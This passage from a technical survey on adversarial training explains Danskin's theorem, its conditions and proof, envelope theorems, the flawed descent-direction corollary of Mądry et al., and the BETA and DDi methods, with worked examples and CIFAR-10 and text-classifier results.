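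The game has an equilibrium even though it is not convex-concave. In it, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero in both classes. The feature is then useless to the defender, who gives it zero weight. At zero weight, all shifts cause the same loss, so the attacker has no reason to change. Every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, which ignores all such weak features.

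In an experiment with 2,000 features, one strong feature agreed with the label 70% of the time and the rest were weak. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unperturbed data but 0% under attack. Minimizing the exact formula for the worst-case loss gave 70% accuracy in both cases.

The robustness of alternating training depends heavily on the number of gradient steps per round. Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, usually taking five steps per round. With one step, as in standard adversarial training, alternating training was about as robust as minimizing the exact worst-case loss. Compared with one step, its robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. The agreement at one step is expected because the worst perturbation for a linear classifier depends only on the signs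 of the weights. If no weight is zero, the gradient with δ held fixed is therefore also the gradient of the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem extends this reasoning to other functions. It does not need a saddle point, because it describes how φ changes when θ moves slightly using only the maximizers at the current θ. θ does not have to be the defender's best reply to any of them. For (θ − δ)² at θ = 0.5, the only maximizer is δ = −1. The slope of g in θ is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3, and the slope of φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)² is also 3. This game has no saddle point, but subtracting 0.1 times the slope still moves θ to 0.2 and lowers φ from 2.25 to 1.44.

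### Should the attacker and the defender share a loss?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to using cross-entropy for both the attacker and the defender. The quantity that matters is the classification error, which is 1 when the network makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on this error. The defender can push the error down by lowering this bound, but the attacker may raise the bound without causing a mistake.

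Their example works for three or more classes. Here it is with four, where the first label is correct and the attacker can produce either of two outputs:

| Output | Probabilities of the four labels | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.35 | Correct |
| B | 0.49, 0.51, 0, 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses A and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with an actual classifier and an exact maximizer. They use three labels with the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, where the first label is correct. The input is (0, −1), and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97 and the classifier is still right. The classifier is wrong at about (0.57, −0.43), where cross-entropy is only 0.92.

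They therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label, the attacker maximizes that label's score minus the correct label's score, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the difference is positive, the perturbation causes a mistake. If the true maximum is negative, no perturbation in S can cause a mistake. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker found. The attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack", and on CIFAR-10 it requires nine searches per image, one for each wrong label.

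Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They tested both the checkpoint that did best on held-out validation data and the final one, using 40-step PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Attack used in training | Unperturbed, best | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
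| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten attack steps, the best checkpoints from BETA and PGD training are almost equally robust. BETA's main advantage in training is that it avoids robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training. Stopping PGD training early avoids most of that decline with less computation. BETA is more clearly useful for testing networks. On nine leading robust models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast.

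Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that using a surrogate for both sides "voids all guarantees" of robustness. A worst-case loss below log 2 still means that no perturbation in S causes a mistake. The average worst-case loss also gives an upper bound on the share of images on which an attacker can fool the model, so lowering it is a sensible aim for the defender. An exact BETA attack gives a tighter upper bound, because the loss at its perturbation cannot exceed the maximum.

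The objection also does not apply when there are only two classes. Cross-entropy then rises whenever the margin falls, so a perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy will cause a mistake if any perturbation can. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses minimax theorems to bound a binary classifier's error under attack in terms of its worst-case surrogate loss. But Frank and Niles-Weed warn that for some commonly used surrogates, minimizing the worst-case loss does not necessarily minimize the error under attack.

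The gradient is also simpler when the attacker and defender share a loss. If the attacker has a different objective, the defender's update can point the wrong way even when the maximizer is unique and exact. Suppose the attacker maximizes −(δ − θ)², and so always picks δ = θ, while the defender's loss is (θ − 2δ)². At θ = 1, with δ held at 1, the slope of the defender's loss is −2, so gradient descent increases θ. But once the attacker responds, the defender's loss is θ², whose slope at θ = 1 is +2, so the update increases the loss. Danskin's theorem does not cover this case because it requires the attacker to maximize the same function that the defender differentiates.

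## Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ(θ), the maximum of g over S, changes with θ. To find this rate, one differentiates g with respect to θ at the current maximizers and treats them as fixed, even though they may move too. The theorem puts conditions on both S and g, and papers that cite it disagree about what those conditions are.

### Defences that the attacker can see

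John M. Danskin did research for the US Navy during the Cold War, according to Katzourakis (2026), in *Semi-differentiability of generalised $L^\infty$ envelopes with applications to supremal functionals*. The problem behind the theorem is older. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, recalls meeting it around 1951 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. One side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities. The other side observes the distribution and then aims its missiles. If F(x, y) is the total value of the cities that survives when the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, the defender wants the x that attains

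the maximum over x of (the minimum over y of F(x, y)).

By the 1960s the same question applied to the weapons themselves. Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles in submarines were systems too large to conceal, so the United States had to expect its opponent to find the best mix of countermeasures against whatever mix of missiles it built.

In an earlier paper (1966), Danskin describes defences that must be built "in concrete" long before a battle. Danskin notes that such problems are not games in the usual sense, because one player moves second with full knowledge of the other's choice. Adversarial training has the same order of moves, because the parameters θ are chosen first and the adversary then chooses a perturbation knowing θ.

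Setting a derivative to zero can fail to find the best defence, as a small example shows. Suppose two cities are worth 6 and 4. The defender has one unit of defence and gives a share θ of it to the first city and 1 − θ to the second. The attacker strikes one city and destroys the undefended fraction of its value, which is 6(1 − θ) for the first city and 4θ for the second. The worst-case loss φ(θ) is the larger of the two. It falls with slope −6 until θ = 0.6, where either strike destroys 2.4, and then rises with slope 4. The best split is at this kink, where φ has no derivative. Such kinks are common in these problems, since a sensible defender keeps strengthening the weakest point until another is equally weak. Danskin therefore worked with the one-sided directional derivative φ'(θ, h).

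### The theorem

The theorem assumes three things:

1. S is nonempty and compact, and it is the same set for every θ.
2. g is continuous, and for each δ in S it has a gradient ∇θ g(θ, δ) at every θ.
3. This gradient is continuous in θ and δ jointly. If θₖ approaches θ and δₖ approaches δ at the same time, then ∇θ g(θₖ, δₖ) approaches ∇θ g(θ, δ).

Then φ has a directional derivative at every θ and in every direction h, and

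φ'(θ, h) = the maximum of h·∇θ g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ at θ.

If there is only one maximizer δ*, then φ has a gradient at θ, and ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*).

In the cities example, S contains two strikes, and both are maximizers at θ = 0.6, with slopes −6 and 4. Moving θ up gives φ'(0.6, +1) = max(−6, 4) = 4. Moving it down reverses the signs and gives φ'(0.6, −1) = max(6, −4) = 6. Both are positive, so the worst-case loss rises in either direction. In general, a minimizer of φ must satisfy φ'(θ, h) ≥ 0 for every h, which replaces the usual condition that the gradient is zero.

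The theorem does not require g to be convex in θ, or to be concave or differentiable in δ. S can be a finite list, a box or something more irregular. This generality makes the theorem attractive for neural networks.

Katzourakis points out that Danskin and some later writers use "derivative" for the one-sided limit without saying so, which has caused some confusion. The theorem guarantees one-sided derivatives but not a gradient. For example, the maximum of θδ over δ in [−1, 1] is |θ|, which has no gradient at zero.

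### The proof

For a fixed θ and direction h, let R be the right-hand side of the formula, the largest value of h·∇θ g(θ, δ) over the maximizers δ at θ. The proof bounds the quotient (φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t from below and above, and shows that both bounds converge to R as t shrinks to zero.

For the lower bound, take any maximizer δ at θ and keep it while θ moves. Then φ(θ) = g(θ, δ), while φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th, δ), because a maximum is at least as large as any single value. Therefore

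(φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t ≥ (g(θ + th, δ) − g(θ, δ))/t.

As t shrinks, the right-hand side tends to h·∇θ g(θ, δ). This holds for every maximizer at θ, including one that attains R, so no limit of the quotient can be below R.

For the upper bound, use a maximizer at the new point instead. Let δₜ be a maximizer at θ + th. Now φ(θ + th) = g(θ + th, δₜ), while φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, δₜ), so

(φ(θ + th) − φ(θ))/t ≤ (g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ))/t = h·∇θ g(θ + sh, δₜ)

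for some s between 0 and t. The last step is the mean value theorem, which says that the average slope over an interval equals the slope at some point inside it.

Let t shrink to zero along any sequence. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the δₜ converges to a point δ̄ in S. For every δ in S we have g(θ + th, δₜ) ≥ g(θ + th, δ), and because g is continuous, the inequality holds in the limit, so δ̄ is a maximizer at θ. By joint continuity, the upper bound converges to h·∇θ g(θ, δ̄) along this subsequence. R is the maximum of h·∇θ g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ at θ, so no limit of the quotient can exceed R. The quotient therefore converges to R.

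When δ* is the only maximizer, R is h·∇θ g(θ, δ*), which is linear in h. In several dimensions, linear directional derivatives alone do not make a function differentiable. But φ is differentiable at θ because it is also locally Lipschitz, meaning that near θ it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The constant can be the largest length of ∇θ g over nearby θ and all δ in S.

This argument treats one image at a time, but it extends to a batch because the directional derivative of an average is the average of the directional derivatives. If each image in the batch has a unique worst perturbation, the gradient of the average worst-case loss is the average of the gradients at those perturbations. Adversarial training uses this average gradient for its update.

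### Why the movement of the maximizer contributes nothing

The formula has no term for the movement of δ* as θ changes, but it still gives the correct slope in a simple example. Let S = [−1, 1] and g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2. For θ between −1 and 1, the maximizer is δ* = θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2. The slope of g in θ is δ, so the theorem gives δ* = θ as the slope of φ, which matches the derivative of θ²/2.

At θ = 0.5 the maximizer is 0.5 and φ is 0.125. Here is what happens as θ moves up by smaller and smaller amounts:

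| New θ | Loss with δ held at 0.5 | Loss at the new maximizer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.13005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.501 | 0.1255 | 0.1255005 | 0.0000005 |

The attacker gains by responding to the new θ, but a step ten times shorter makes that gain a hundred times smaller. The gain divided by the step length therefore goes to zero as the step shrinks, so the gain contributes nothing to the derivative.

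The chain rule explains the pattern. When δ* changes smoothly with θ,

dφ/dθ = ∂g/∂θ + (∂g/∂δ) · (dδ*/dθ), with both partial derivatives taken at δ*.

If δ* lies in the interior of S, then ∂g/∂δ = 0 there, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by changing δ slightly. The last term is therefore zero, however fast δ* moves.

On the boundary of S, ∂g/∂δ need not be zero. At θ = 2 in the same example, the maximizer is δ* = 1 and ∂g/∂δ = θ − δ = 1. A larger δ would raise the loss but lies outside S. For θ near 2 this slope stays positive, so δ* stays at 1. The last term is zero again, this time because dδ*/dθ = 0. The loss goes from 1.5 at θ = 2 to 1.6 at θ = 2.1, a slope of exactly δ* = 1. In a box with thousands of coordinates, the same reasoning applies to each one. A coordinate strictly inside its limits has zero slope, and a coordinate at its limit with a nonzero slope stays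 there when θ changes slightly. The attack on the two-weight logistic regression model was an example of the second case, because the worst perturbation stayed in a corner of the box until a weight changed sign.

If the boundary is curved, the maximizer can slide along it. Let S be the disc of radius 1 and g(θ, δ) = θ·δ, for θ and δ in the plane. The maximizer δ* is θ divided by its length, and φ(θ) is the length of θ. At θ = (3, 4), δ* is (0.6, 0.8) and φ is 5. The slope of g in δ is θ, which points straight out of the disc at δ*, and δ* can only move at right angles to it, so the dot product of the slope and the movement is zero. For θ = (3, 4.1), the theorem's linear prediction is 5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 5.08, and the true value is about 5.0804.

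The chain rule requires the maximizer δ* to be differentiable in θ, but Danskin's theorem does not. For example, if S = [−1, 1] and g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ⁴/4, then for |θ| ≤ 1 the maximizer is the cube root of θ, which has infinite slope at θ = 0. The maximum value φ(θ) = ¾|θ|^(4/3) is still differentiable there, and its slope is 0, which matches the theorem.

φ can differ from g with δ held at the maximizer even close to the current θ, so the shorter intuition that Mądry and colleagues give, that the two are locally the same function, is not quite right. In the quadratic example at θ = 0.5, φ is the parabola θ²/2 and g(θ, 0.5) is the line 0.5θ − 0.125. They have the same value and slope at that point, which is enough for the first-order claim, but the parabola is higher everywhere else. φ may curve upwards much more sharply than g does at a fixed δ, so a step that is short enough for g may be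 too long for φ.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The theorem also requires g to be continuous in δ. The version that Mądry and colleagues state omits this condition and assumes only that the gradient in θ is continuous. Without continuity in δ, the maximum may not exist. For example, let S = [0, 1], and let g(θ, δ) equal δ for δ below 1 and 0 at δ = 1. The gradient in θ is zero everywhere and therefore continuous, but no δ attains a maximum. The omission is harmless for neural networks, whose losses are continuous in the input.

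Joint continuity of the gradient is a subtler matter. Let S = [0, 1] and

g(θ, δ) = 2θ²δ/(θ² + δ²) − δ/2, with g(θ, 0) = 0 for every θ.

At θ = 0 the loss is −δ/2, so δ = 0 is the only maximizer. Since g(θ, 0) is zero for every θ, its gradient in θ is 0, and the formula would give φ'(0, h) = 0. But an attacker who picks δ = |θ| gets a loss of |θ| − |θ|/2, so φ(θ) ≥ |θ|/2 for θ between −1 and 1, and φ has a kink at zero. Near zero, φ(θ) ≈ 0.59|θ|, attained at δ ≈ 0.68|θ|.

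This function g is continuous, and its gradient in θ is 4θδ³/(θ² + δ²)² when δ is positive. The gradient is continuous in each variable when the other is held fixed, but along the line δ = θ it equals 1 at every positive θ and 0 at the origin. In the proof, the maximizers δₜ therefore converge to the right limit, but the gradients at them do not converge to the gradient at that limit. The example also shows that a unique maximizer is not enough on its own, even when it moves continuously with θ. *On the (Non-)Differentiability of the Optimal Value Function* (Oyama and Takenawa, 2018) gives further examples in which the solution is unique but the value function has no derivative.

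The theorem can fail when S is not compact. Let S = {0, 1, 2, 3, …}, which is unbounded and so not compact, with g(θ, 0) = 0 and g(θ, n) = θ − 1/n for n ≥ 1. At θ = 0 the only maximizer is 0, with slope 0. For any positive θ, the attacker can get a loss as close to θ as desired by choosing a large enough n. If φ denotes the least upper bound of the losses, then φ(θ) = max(θ, 0), whose slope to the right of zero is 1, whereas the theorem would give 0. If S stopped at some largest number N, φ would have its kink at θ = 1/N and be flat around zero, as the theorem requires, but the kink approaches zero as N grows.

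Weaker assumptions can replace compactness. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states a version that directly assumes what the upper bound in the proof needs: maximizers exist at nearby θ, sequences of them have subsequences that converge to a maximizer at the current θ, and the gradients converge along with them. Katzourakis instead computes the derivative from the δ whose loss is within τ of the least upper bound, then lets τ shrink to zero. In the whole-number example, the perturbations within τ of the best at θ = 0 are 0 and every n of at least 1/τ. Their slopes are 0 and 1, and the larger one is the correct answer. The formula requires the gradients to be continuous in θ uniformly over S, so it does not apply to the example before that one.

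The box in adversarial training is compact because it is bounded and closed. It is closed because its definition allows changes of at most ε. If every change had to be strictly smaller than ε, a linear classifier would usually have no worst perturbation, since the attacker could always go a little closer to the limit.

Finally, S must not depend on θ. If S(θ) = [0, θ] for positive θ and g(θ, δ) = δ, then φ(θ) = θ has slope 1 even though g does not depend on θ, because the attacker's set of choices grows with θ. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives another example, in which −y² + y + 2x + 2 is maximized over all y with y + x ≥ 0. The slope in x with y fixed is always 2. Near x = −1, the constraint rules out the unconstrained maximizer y = ½, so the best allowed y is −x and the maximum is −x² + x + 2. Its slope at x = −1 is 3. The extra 1 comes from the constraint loosening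 as x increases. The economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal published an envelope theorem in 2002 that accounts for this term with a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the maximum improves as the constraint loosens.

A change of variables can sometimes remove the set's dependence on θ. Substituting δ = θu with u in [0, 1] turns the first of these two problems into maximizing θu over a fixed interval. The derivative of θu with respect to θ is u, which equals 1 at the maximizer, so Danskin's theorem gives the right answer. Ordinary adversarial training does not need such a substitution because the set of valid perturbations does not depend on the network's parameters. The set may depend on the image, for instance because a pixel cannot be brighter than 255.

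If a network is built entirely from continuously differentiable functions, such as the softplus log(1 + eᵘ), the loss and its gradient are continuous in θ and δ together, so all the conditions hold. ReLU networks lack a gradient at some θ, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also assumes exact maximizers, which PGD is not guaranteed to find.

### The envelope theorem in economics

Economists use the same formula under the name "envelope theorem". For each δ, the graph of g(θ, δ) as a function of θ is a curve. The graph of φ runs along the top of these curves and is called their upper envelope. Hosoya (2025), in *Clarke Differentials and the Envelope Theorem in Dynamic Programming*, observes that the name "envelope theorem" covers many different results.

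The quadratic example can describe a firm's profit. Let θ be the price of a good, δ the amount the firm produces, and δ²/2 the cost of production. Then θδ − δ²/2 is profit, and φ(θ) is the highest profit the firm can make at that price. By the theorem, when the price rises slightly, the highest profit rises at a rate equal to current output. The firm will adjust its output, but this has no first-order effect on profit. Economists call this special case Hotelling's lemma.

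Textbook derivations often use the chain rule, as above. Oyama (2024), in *Envelope Theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Tokyo, argues that this hides the difficult part. If φ has a gradient at θ, the formula takes only a few lines to prove. For any maximizer δ̄ at θ, the difference g(u, δ̄) − φ(u) is never positive and is zero at u = θ. It therefore has a maximum at θ, so its gradient there is zero, and ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ̄). The proof doesn't need compactness or a derivative in δ, but it assumes that ∇φ(θ) exists, and Oyama calls this existence the real content of an envelope theorem.

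Milgrom and Segal's best-known result is of this type. It allows any choice set but assumes that the derivative of φ exists. Danskin's theorem assumes more about S and g, but it gives one-sided derivatives everywhere, including at kinks. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) builds on Milgrom and Segal because it requires a full gradient, which Danskin's assumptions do not guarantee. Oyama and Takenawa show that neither theorem follows from the other.

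The short proof also shows that a tie between maximizers matters only when their gradients differ. Where φ has a gradient, every maximizer must give that same gradient, as *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) derives from Danskin's theorem. Conversely, under Danskin's conditions, φ has a gradient wherever all the maximizers share one. For example, if g(θ, δ) = θδ² with S = [−1, 1], then δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie at θ = 1, but both have slope 1, and φ(θ) = θ is differentiable there. Some summaries of the theorem, including the one by Katzourakis, go too far by implying that φ is differentiable only where the maximizer is unique.

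Ties between maximizers with different gradients do produce kinks, and making g smoother does not prevent them. Oyama's example is the polynomial

f(x, q) = −x⁴/4 − qx³/3 + x²/2 + qx − 1/4, for q between −1 and 1.

As a function of x, it has two peaks, at x = −1 and x = 1, with heights −2q/3 and 2q/3. Its maximum over x is therefore (2/3)|q|. As q increases through zero, the maximizer jumps from x = −1 to x = 1, and the slope of the maximum with respect to q jumps from −2/3 to 2/3.

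### The convex version

When g is convex in θ for every δ, the theorem has a stronger form. It goes back to the MIT doctoral thesis of Bertsekas (1971), in *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, a work on control problems in which the engineer knows only a set that contains the disturbances. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is convex as well. The conclusion is about its subgradients. A subgradient of φ at θ is a vector v such that

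φ(u) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(u − θ) for every u.

In one dimension, v is the slope of a line that touches the graph of φ at θ and never goes above it. At a kink there are many such lines. The set of all subgradients at θ is the subdifferential, ∂φ(θ), and the convex version says that

∂φ(θ) = the convex hull of the gradients ∇θ g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ at θ.

The convex hull of a set of vectors contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the cities example, the subdifferential at θ = 0.6 is the whole interval from −6 to 4. It contains 0, which for a convex function means that θ = 0.6 is a global minimizer.

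One half of the formula has a simple proof. If δ is a maximizer at θ, then for every u

φ(u) ≥ g(u, δ) ≥ g(θ, δ) + ∇θ g(θ, δ)·(u − θ) = φ(θ) + ∇θ g(θ, δ)·(u − θ).

The middle step uses convexity. The gradient at any maximizer the attack might return is therefore a subgradient of φ. Bertsekas's general result does not require g to be differentiable in θ and uses subgradients of g instead of gradients.

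If θ is not already a minimizer of φ, a short enough step against a subgradient brings it closer to every minimizer, though the step may raise φ. This guarantee holds for logistic regression, whose worst-case loss is convex in the weights. It does not carry over to deep networks, whose loss is not convex in θ, because the gradient of a nonconvex function need not be a subgradient. For example, φ(θ) = −θ² has gradient 0 at θ = 0, but 0 is not a subgradient there, since φ(1) = −1 is below φ(0) = 0.

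The convex-hull formula still holds without convexity if ∂φ is the Clarke subdifferential, the convex hull of the limits of gradients at points approaching θ where φ is differentiable. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* cites Danskin for the formula in this setting. The vectors in the set still describe how φ behaves near θ, but they no longer give lower bounds on φ far away.

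### Which version papers on adversarial training cite

Mądry and colleagues cite the version of Danskin's theorem that does not assume convexity. It gives a formula for directional derivatives and, when the maximizer is unique, for the gradient. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) repeats this version almost word for word.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites the convex version under the same name. That version suits the paper's analysis, which concerns a model with Gaussian data rather than a deep network. The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the paper changes variables before applying the theorem. The convexity assumption fails for neural networks, so this version of the theorem can't be carried over to them. Liang and colleagues instead use Danskin's theorem for losses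 that are smooth in θ and a more general theorem for those that are not.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states the theorem most loosely, saying that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the optimum. It warns that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but does not mention whether the optimum must be unique. The equation is correct when each image has one worst perturbation, or several with the same gradient. In the two-cities example at θ = 0.6, the gradient of the maximum does not exist, and the gradient at the optimum could be −6 or 4, depending on which strike the attacker picks.

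## When several perturbations are equally bad

### The corollary and its proof

Danskin's theorem describes how fast φ changes in each direction, but a training method also has to pick a direction. Mądry and colleagues justified their choice with Corollary A.2, in the appendix to their 2017 paper. They claimed that for any maximizer δ̄ at θ, even if it is not the only one, the negative of the gradient ∇θ g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ whenever that gradient is not zero. If the corollary were true, adversarial training could use whichever of several equally bad perturbations the attack returned.

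The proof is one line long. Let h = ∇θ g(θ, δ̄), the gradient itself and not its negative. Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all the maximizers, and δ̄ is one of them, so

φ'(θ, h) = the maximum of h·∇θ g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ ≥ h·h = ‖h‖² > 0.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that the gradient "gives a descent direction". But the inequality proves only that φ rises along h. The corollary needs φ to fall along −h, which would follow if φ had a gradient at θ, because φ'(θ, −h) would then equal −φ'(θ, h). At a kink, both can be positive. Putting −h into Danskin's formula gives

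φ'(θ, −h) = the maximum of −h·∇θ g(θ, δ) over all maximizers δ ≥ −‖h‖².

This bound limits how fast φ can fall along −h, but it does not guarantee that φ falls at all.

Latorre and colleagues published a counterexample in 2023, six years after the corollary appeared. The simplest version is g(θ, δ) = θδ with S = [−1, 1], so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ in S is a maximizer. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so by the corollary −1 should be a descent direction. But a step of length η in that direction, however small, takes θ from 0 to −η and raises φ from 0 to η. Cevher labels the corollary "proven wrong!" in *Mathematics of Data* (2023), a set of course slides that includes this example.

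The same argument is valid for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it for an attack that changes the input and the model together to lower the smallest loss over the allowed inputs. Danskin's formula then has a minimum in place of the maximum, so the rate of change along −h is at most −‖h‖², and −h is a descent direction. This works because lowering any one of several tied numbers lowers their minimum, whereas lowering their maximum requires lowering all of them.

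### A step has to lower every tied loss

The |θ| example has a weakness. Its kink is at the minimum of φ, where no direction could have been a descent direction, so a defender of the corollary might reply that training was finished anyway. With two parameters, the corollary can also fail at a point from which φ can still fall. Let

g(θ, δ) = 10θ₁δ + θ₂, with S = [−1, 1], so that φ(θ) = 10|θ₁| + θ₂.

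At θ = (0, 0) every δ is again a maximizer, and the gradient for each δ is (10δ, 1). If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), and a step of size t against it moves θ to (−10t, −t). There φ equals 100t − t = 99t, so the step raises φ at a rate of 99. Moving along (0, −1) instead keeps θ₁ at zero and lowers φ at a rate of 1.

Danskin's formula shows that if v is the gradient at a single maximizer, then −v is a descent direction exactly when v·w is positive for the gradient w at every maximizer. This means that v must make an acute angle with all the other gradients. The gradients (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have the dot product −99, so a small step against the gradient at δ = 1 lowers the loss there but raises it at δ = −1. Cevher says that −v is guaranteed to be a descent direction only when the maximizer is unique. This is a little too strict, since −v is also a descent direction when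 two tied maximizers have the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose dot product is 5.

In the two-parameter example, PGD would almost always give a bad direction. At θ₁ = 0 the loss does not depend on δ, so its gradient in δ is zero and PGD returns its random starting point. The step against (10δ, 1) changes φ at a rate of 100|δ| − 1, which is negative only if |δ| is below 0.01. With a uniformly random start, that happens one time in a hundred.

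Mądry and colleagues state the corollary for a single image and treat this as no loss of generality. That would be harmless if the corollary were correct, but here the number of images matters because one tie in a large batch may have little effect. Suppose that 99 images have a worst-case loss of θ₂ and one has the loss in the example. If the attack returns δ = 1 for that one, the average gradient is (0.1, 1). When θ moves along the negative of this gradient, the worst-case loss of each of the 99 images falls at a rate of 1 and that of the tied image stays constant, so the average falls at a rate of 0.99. If all 100 images had the same tie and the attack returned δ = 1 for each, the average would rise at a rate of 99, as before.

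### The shortest vector

When several maximizers tie, the direction of steepest descent for φ depends on the gradients at all of them. Let C be the convex hull of these gradients, and let v* be the shortest vector in C. If v* is not zero, then −v* is the direction of steepest descent.

The proof uses one fact about convex sets: v·v* ≥ ‖v*‖² for every v in C. If some v broke this rule, then moving from v* a short way towards v would produce a shorter vector that is still in C. It follows that −v·v* is at most −‖v*‖² for every v in C, and therefore

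φ'(θ, −v*) = −‖v*‖².

For a direction h of length 1, φ'(θ, h) is at least h·v*, which is at least −‖v*‖. The direction −v*/‖v*‖ attains this bound, so it is the steepest descent direction. If v* is zero, then φ'(θ, h) ≥ 0 for every h and no descent direction exists.

In the two-parameter example, C is the line segment from (−10, 1) to (10, 1). Its shortest vector is (0, 1), which gives the descent direction found above. For |θ| at θ = 0, C is the interval from −1 to 1, so v* is zero, as it should be at a minimum.

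A step against the ordinary average of the gradients can raise φ. Suppose two maximizers have the gradients (5, 1) and (−1, 1). The average is (2, 1), and a step against it lowers the loss at the first maximizer at a rate of 11 but raises the loss at the second at a rate of 1, so φ rises. The shortest vector weights the first gradient by 1/6 and the second by 5/6, which again gives (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses at a rate of 1.

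Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the attack several times, to collect several perturbations with a high loss.
2. Compute the gradient in θ at each of them.
3. Find the weights, nonnegative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the gradients is shortest.
4. Move θ against that average.

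The weights are easy to compute. The squared length of the weighted average depends only on the dot products between pairs of gradients, so with ten perturbations, minimizing it is a convex problem in ten variables, however many parameters the network has. Finding the perturbations takes much more computation. With seven attack steps, ordinary adversarial training computes eight gradients per update, whereas DDi with ten perturbations computes 80.

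In the EPFL doctoral thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre Gomez (2023) calls the result the "first theoretically correct descent method for Adversarial Training". The theory holds for the complete set of maximizers, but an algorithm has only the ones it finds. If two runs of the attack in the example return δ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the shortest average of their gradients is (9, 1), and a step against it raises φ at a rate of 89. Two random starts have the same sign half the time, while ten starts all have the same sign with a chance of 1 in 512.

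Including too many perturbations is a much smaller problem than missing some. Suppose DDi adds a perturbation that is not a maximizer to a complete set of maximizers. The hull becomes larger, so its shortest vector v* may become shorter, but v·v* ≥ ‖v*‖² still holds for all the true maximizers. The direction therefore remains a descent direction for φ unless v* is zero, though φ may fall more slowly than it could.

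### DDi in training

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with training on a single PGD perturbation. They first ran both methods for 50 iterations on a synthetic problem with two parameters. DDi found better directions there, as one would expect on a problem small enough for its kinks to show. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, which Cevher reproduces, they trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data).

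On CIFAR-10 the advantage was narrower. Latorre and colleagues report that DDi was more stable than PGD, and that robustness rose faster with DDi early in training in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization. Batch normalization layers rescale their inputs using the mean and variance over the current batch. For networks with both ReLU and batch normalization, the usual combination in image classifiers, PGD still gave better results. They say that current theory cannot explain this.

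Both components fall outside the theory. ReLU has its own kink, so g may have no gradient in θ. Batch normalization makes the loss on each image depend on the other images in the batch, so the average loss no longer splits into a separate maximum for each image. In a University of Warwick talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, Cevher, a co-author of both papers, presented an ablation that adds these components back to the network, along with momentum. Momentum is a common modification of SGD in which each step follows a running average of recent gradients.

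Momentum may partly explain PGD's good results, though this is a conjecture. When training jumps back and forth across a kink, the gradient alternates between (10, 1) and (−10, 1). A running average of the two is close to (0, 1), the vector that DDi computes in a single update. Ordinary training with momentum may therefore get some of the benefit of combining maximizers without extra computation.

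DDi has had a less favourable test on text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied it to a classifier for the Rotten Tomatoes dataset of film reviews, with attacks that change words or characters. The paper shows that some training methods make a classifier's probabilities so extreme that attacks can't tell which changes are helping, although successful attacks still exist. An attacker can get around this by dividing the network's scores by a constant, called a temperature, while searching for an adversarial example, and then using the example on the original network. These are the shares of reviews that the classifiers got right under TextFooler, one of the attacks:

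| Training | Ordinary attack | Attack with adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.8% | – |
| Standard, with normalized gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% |
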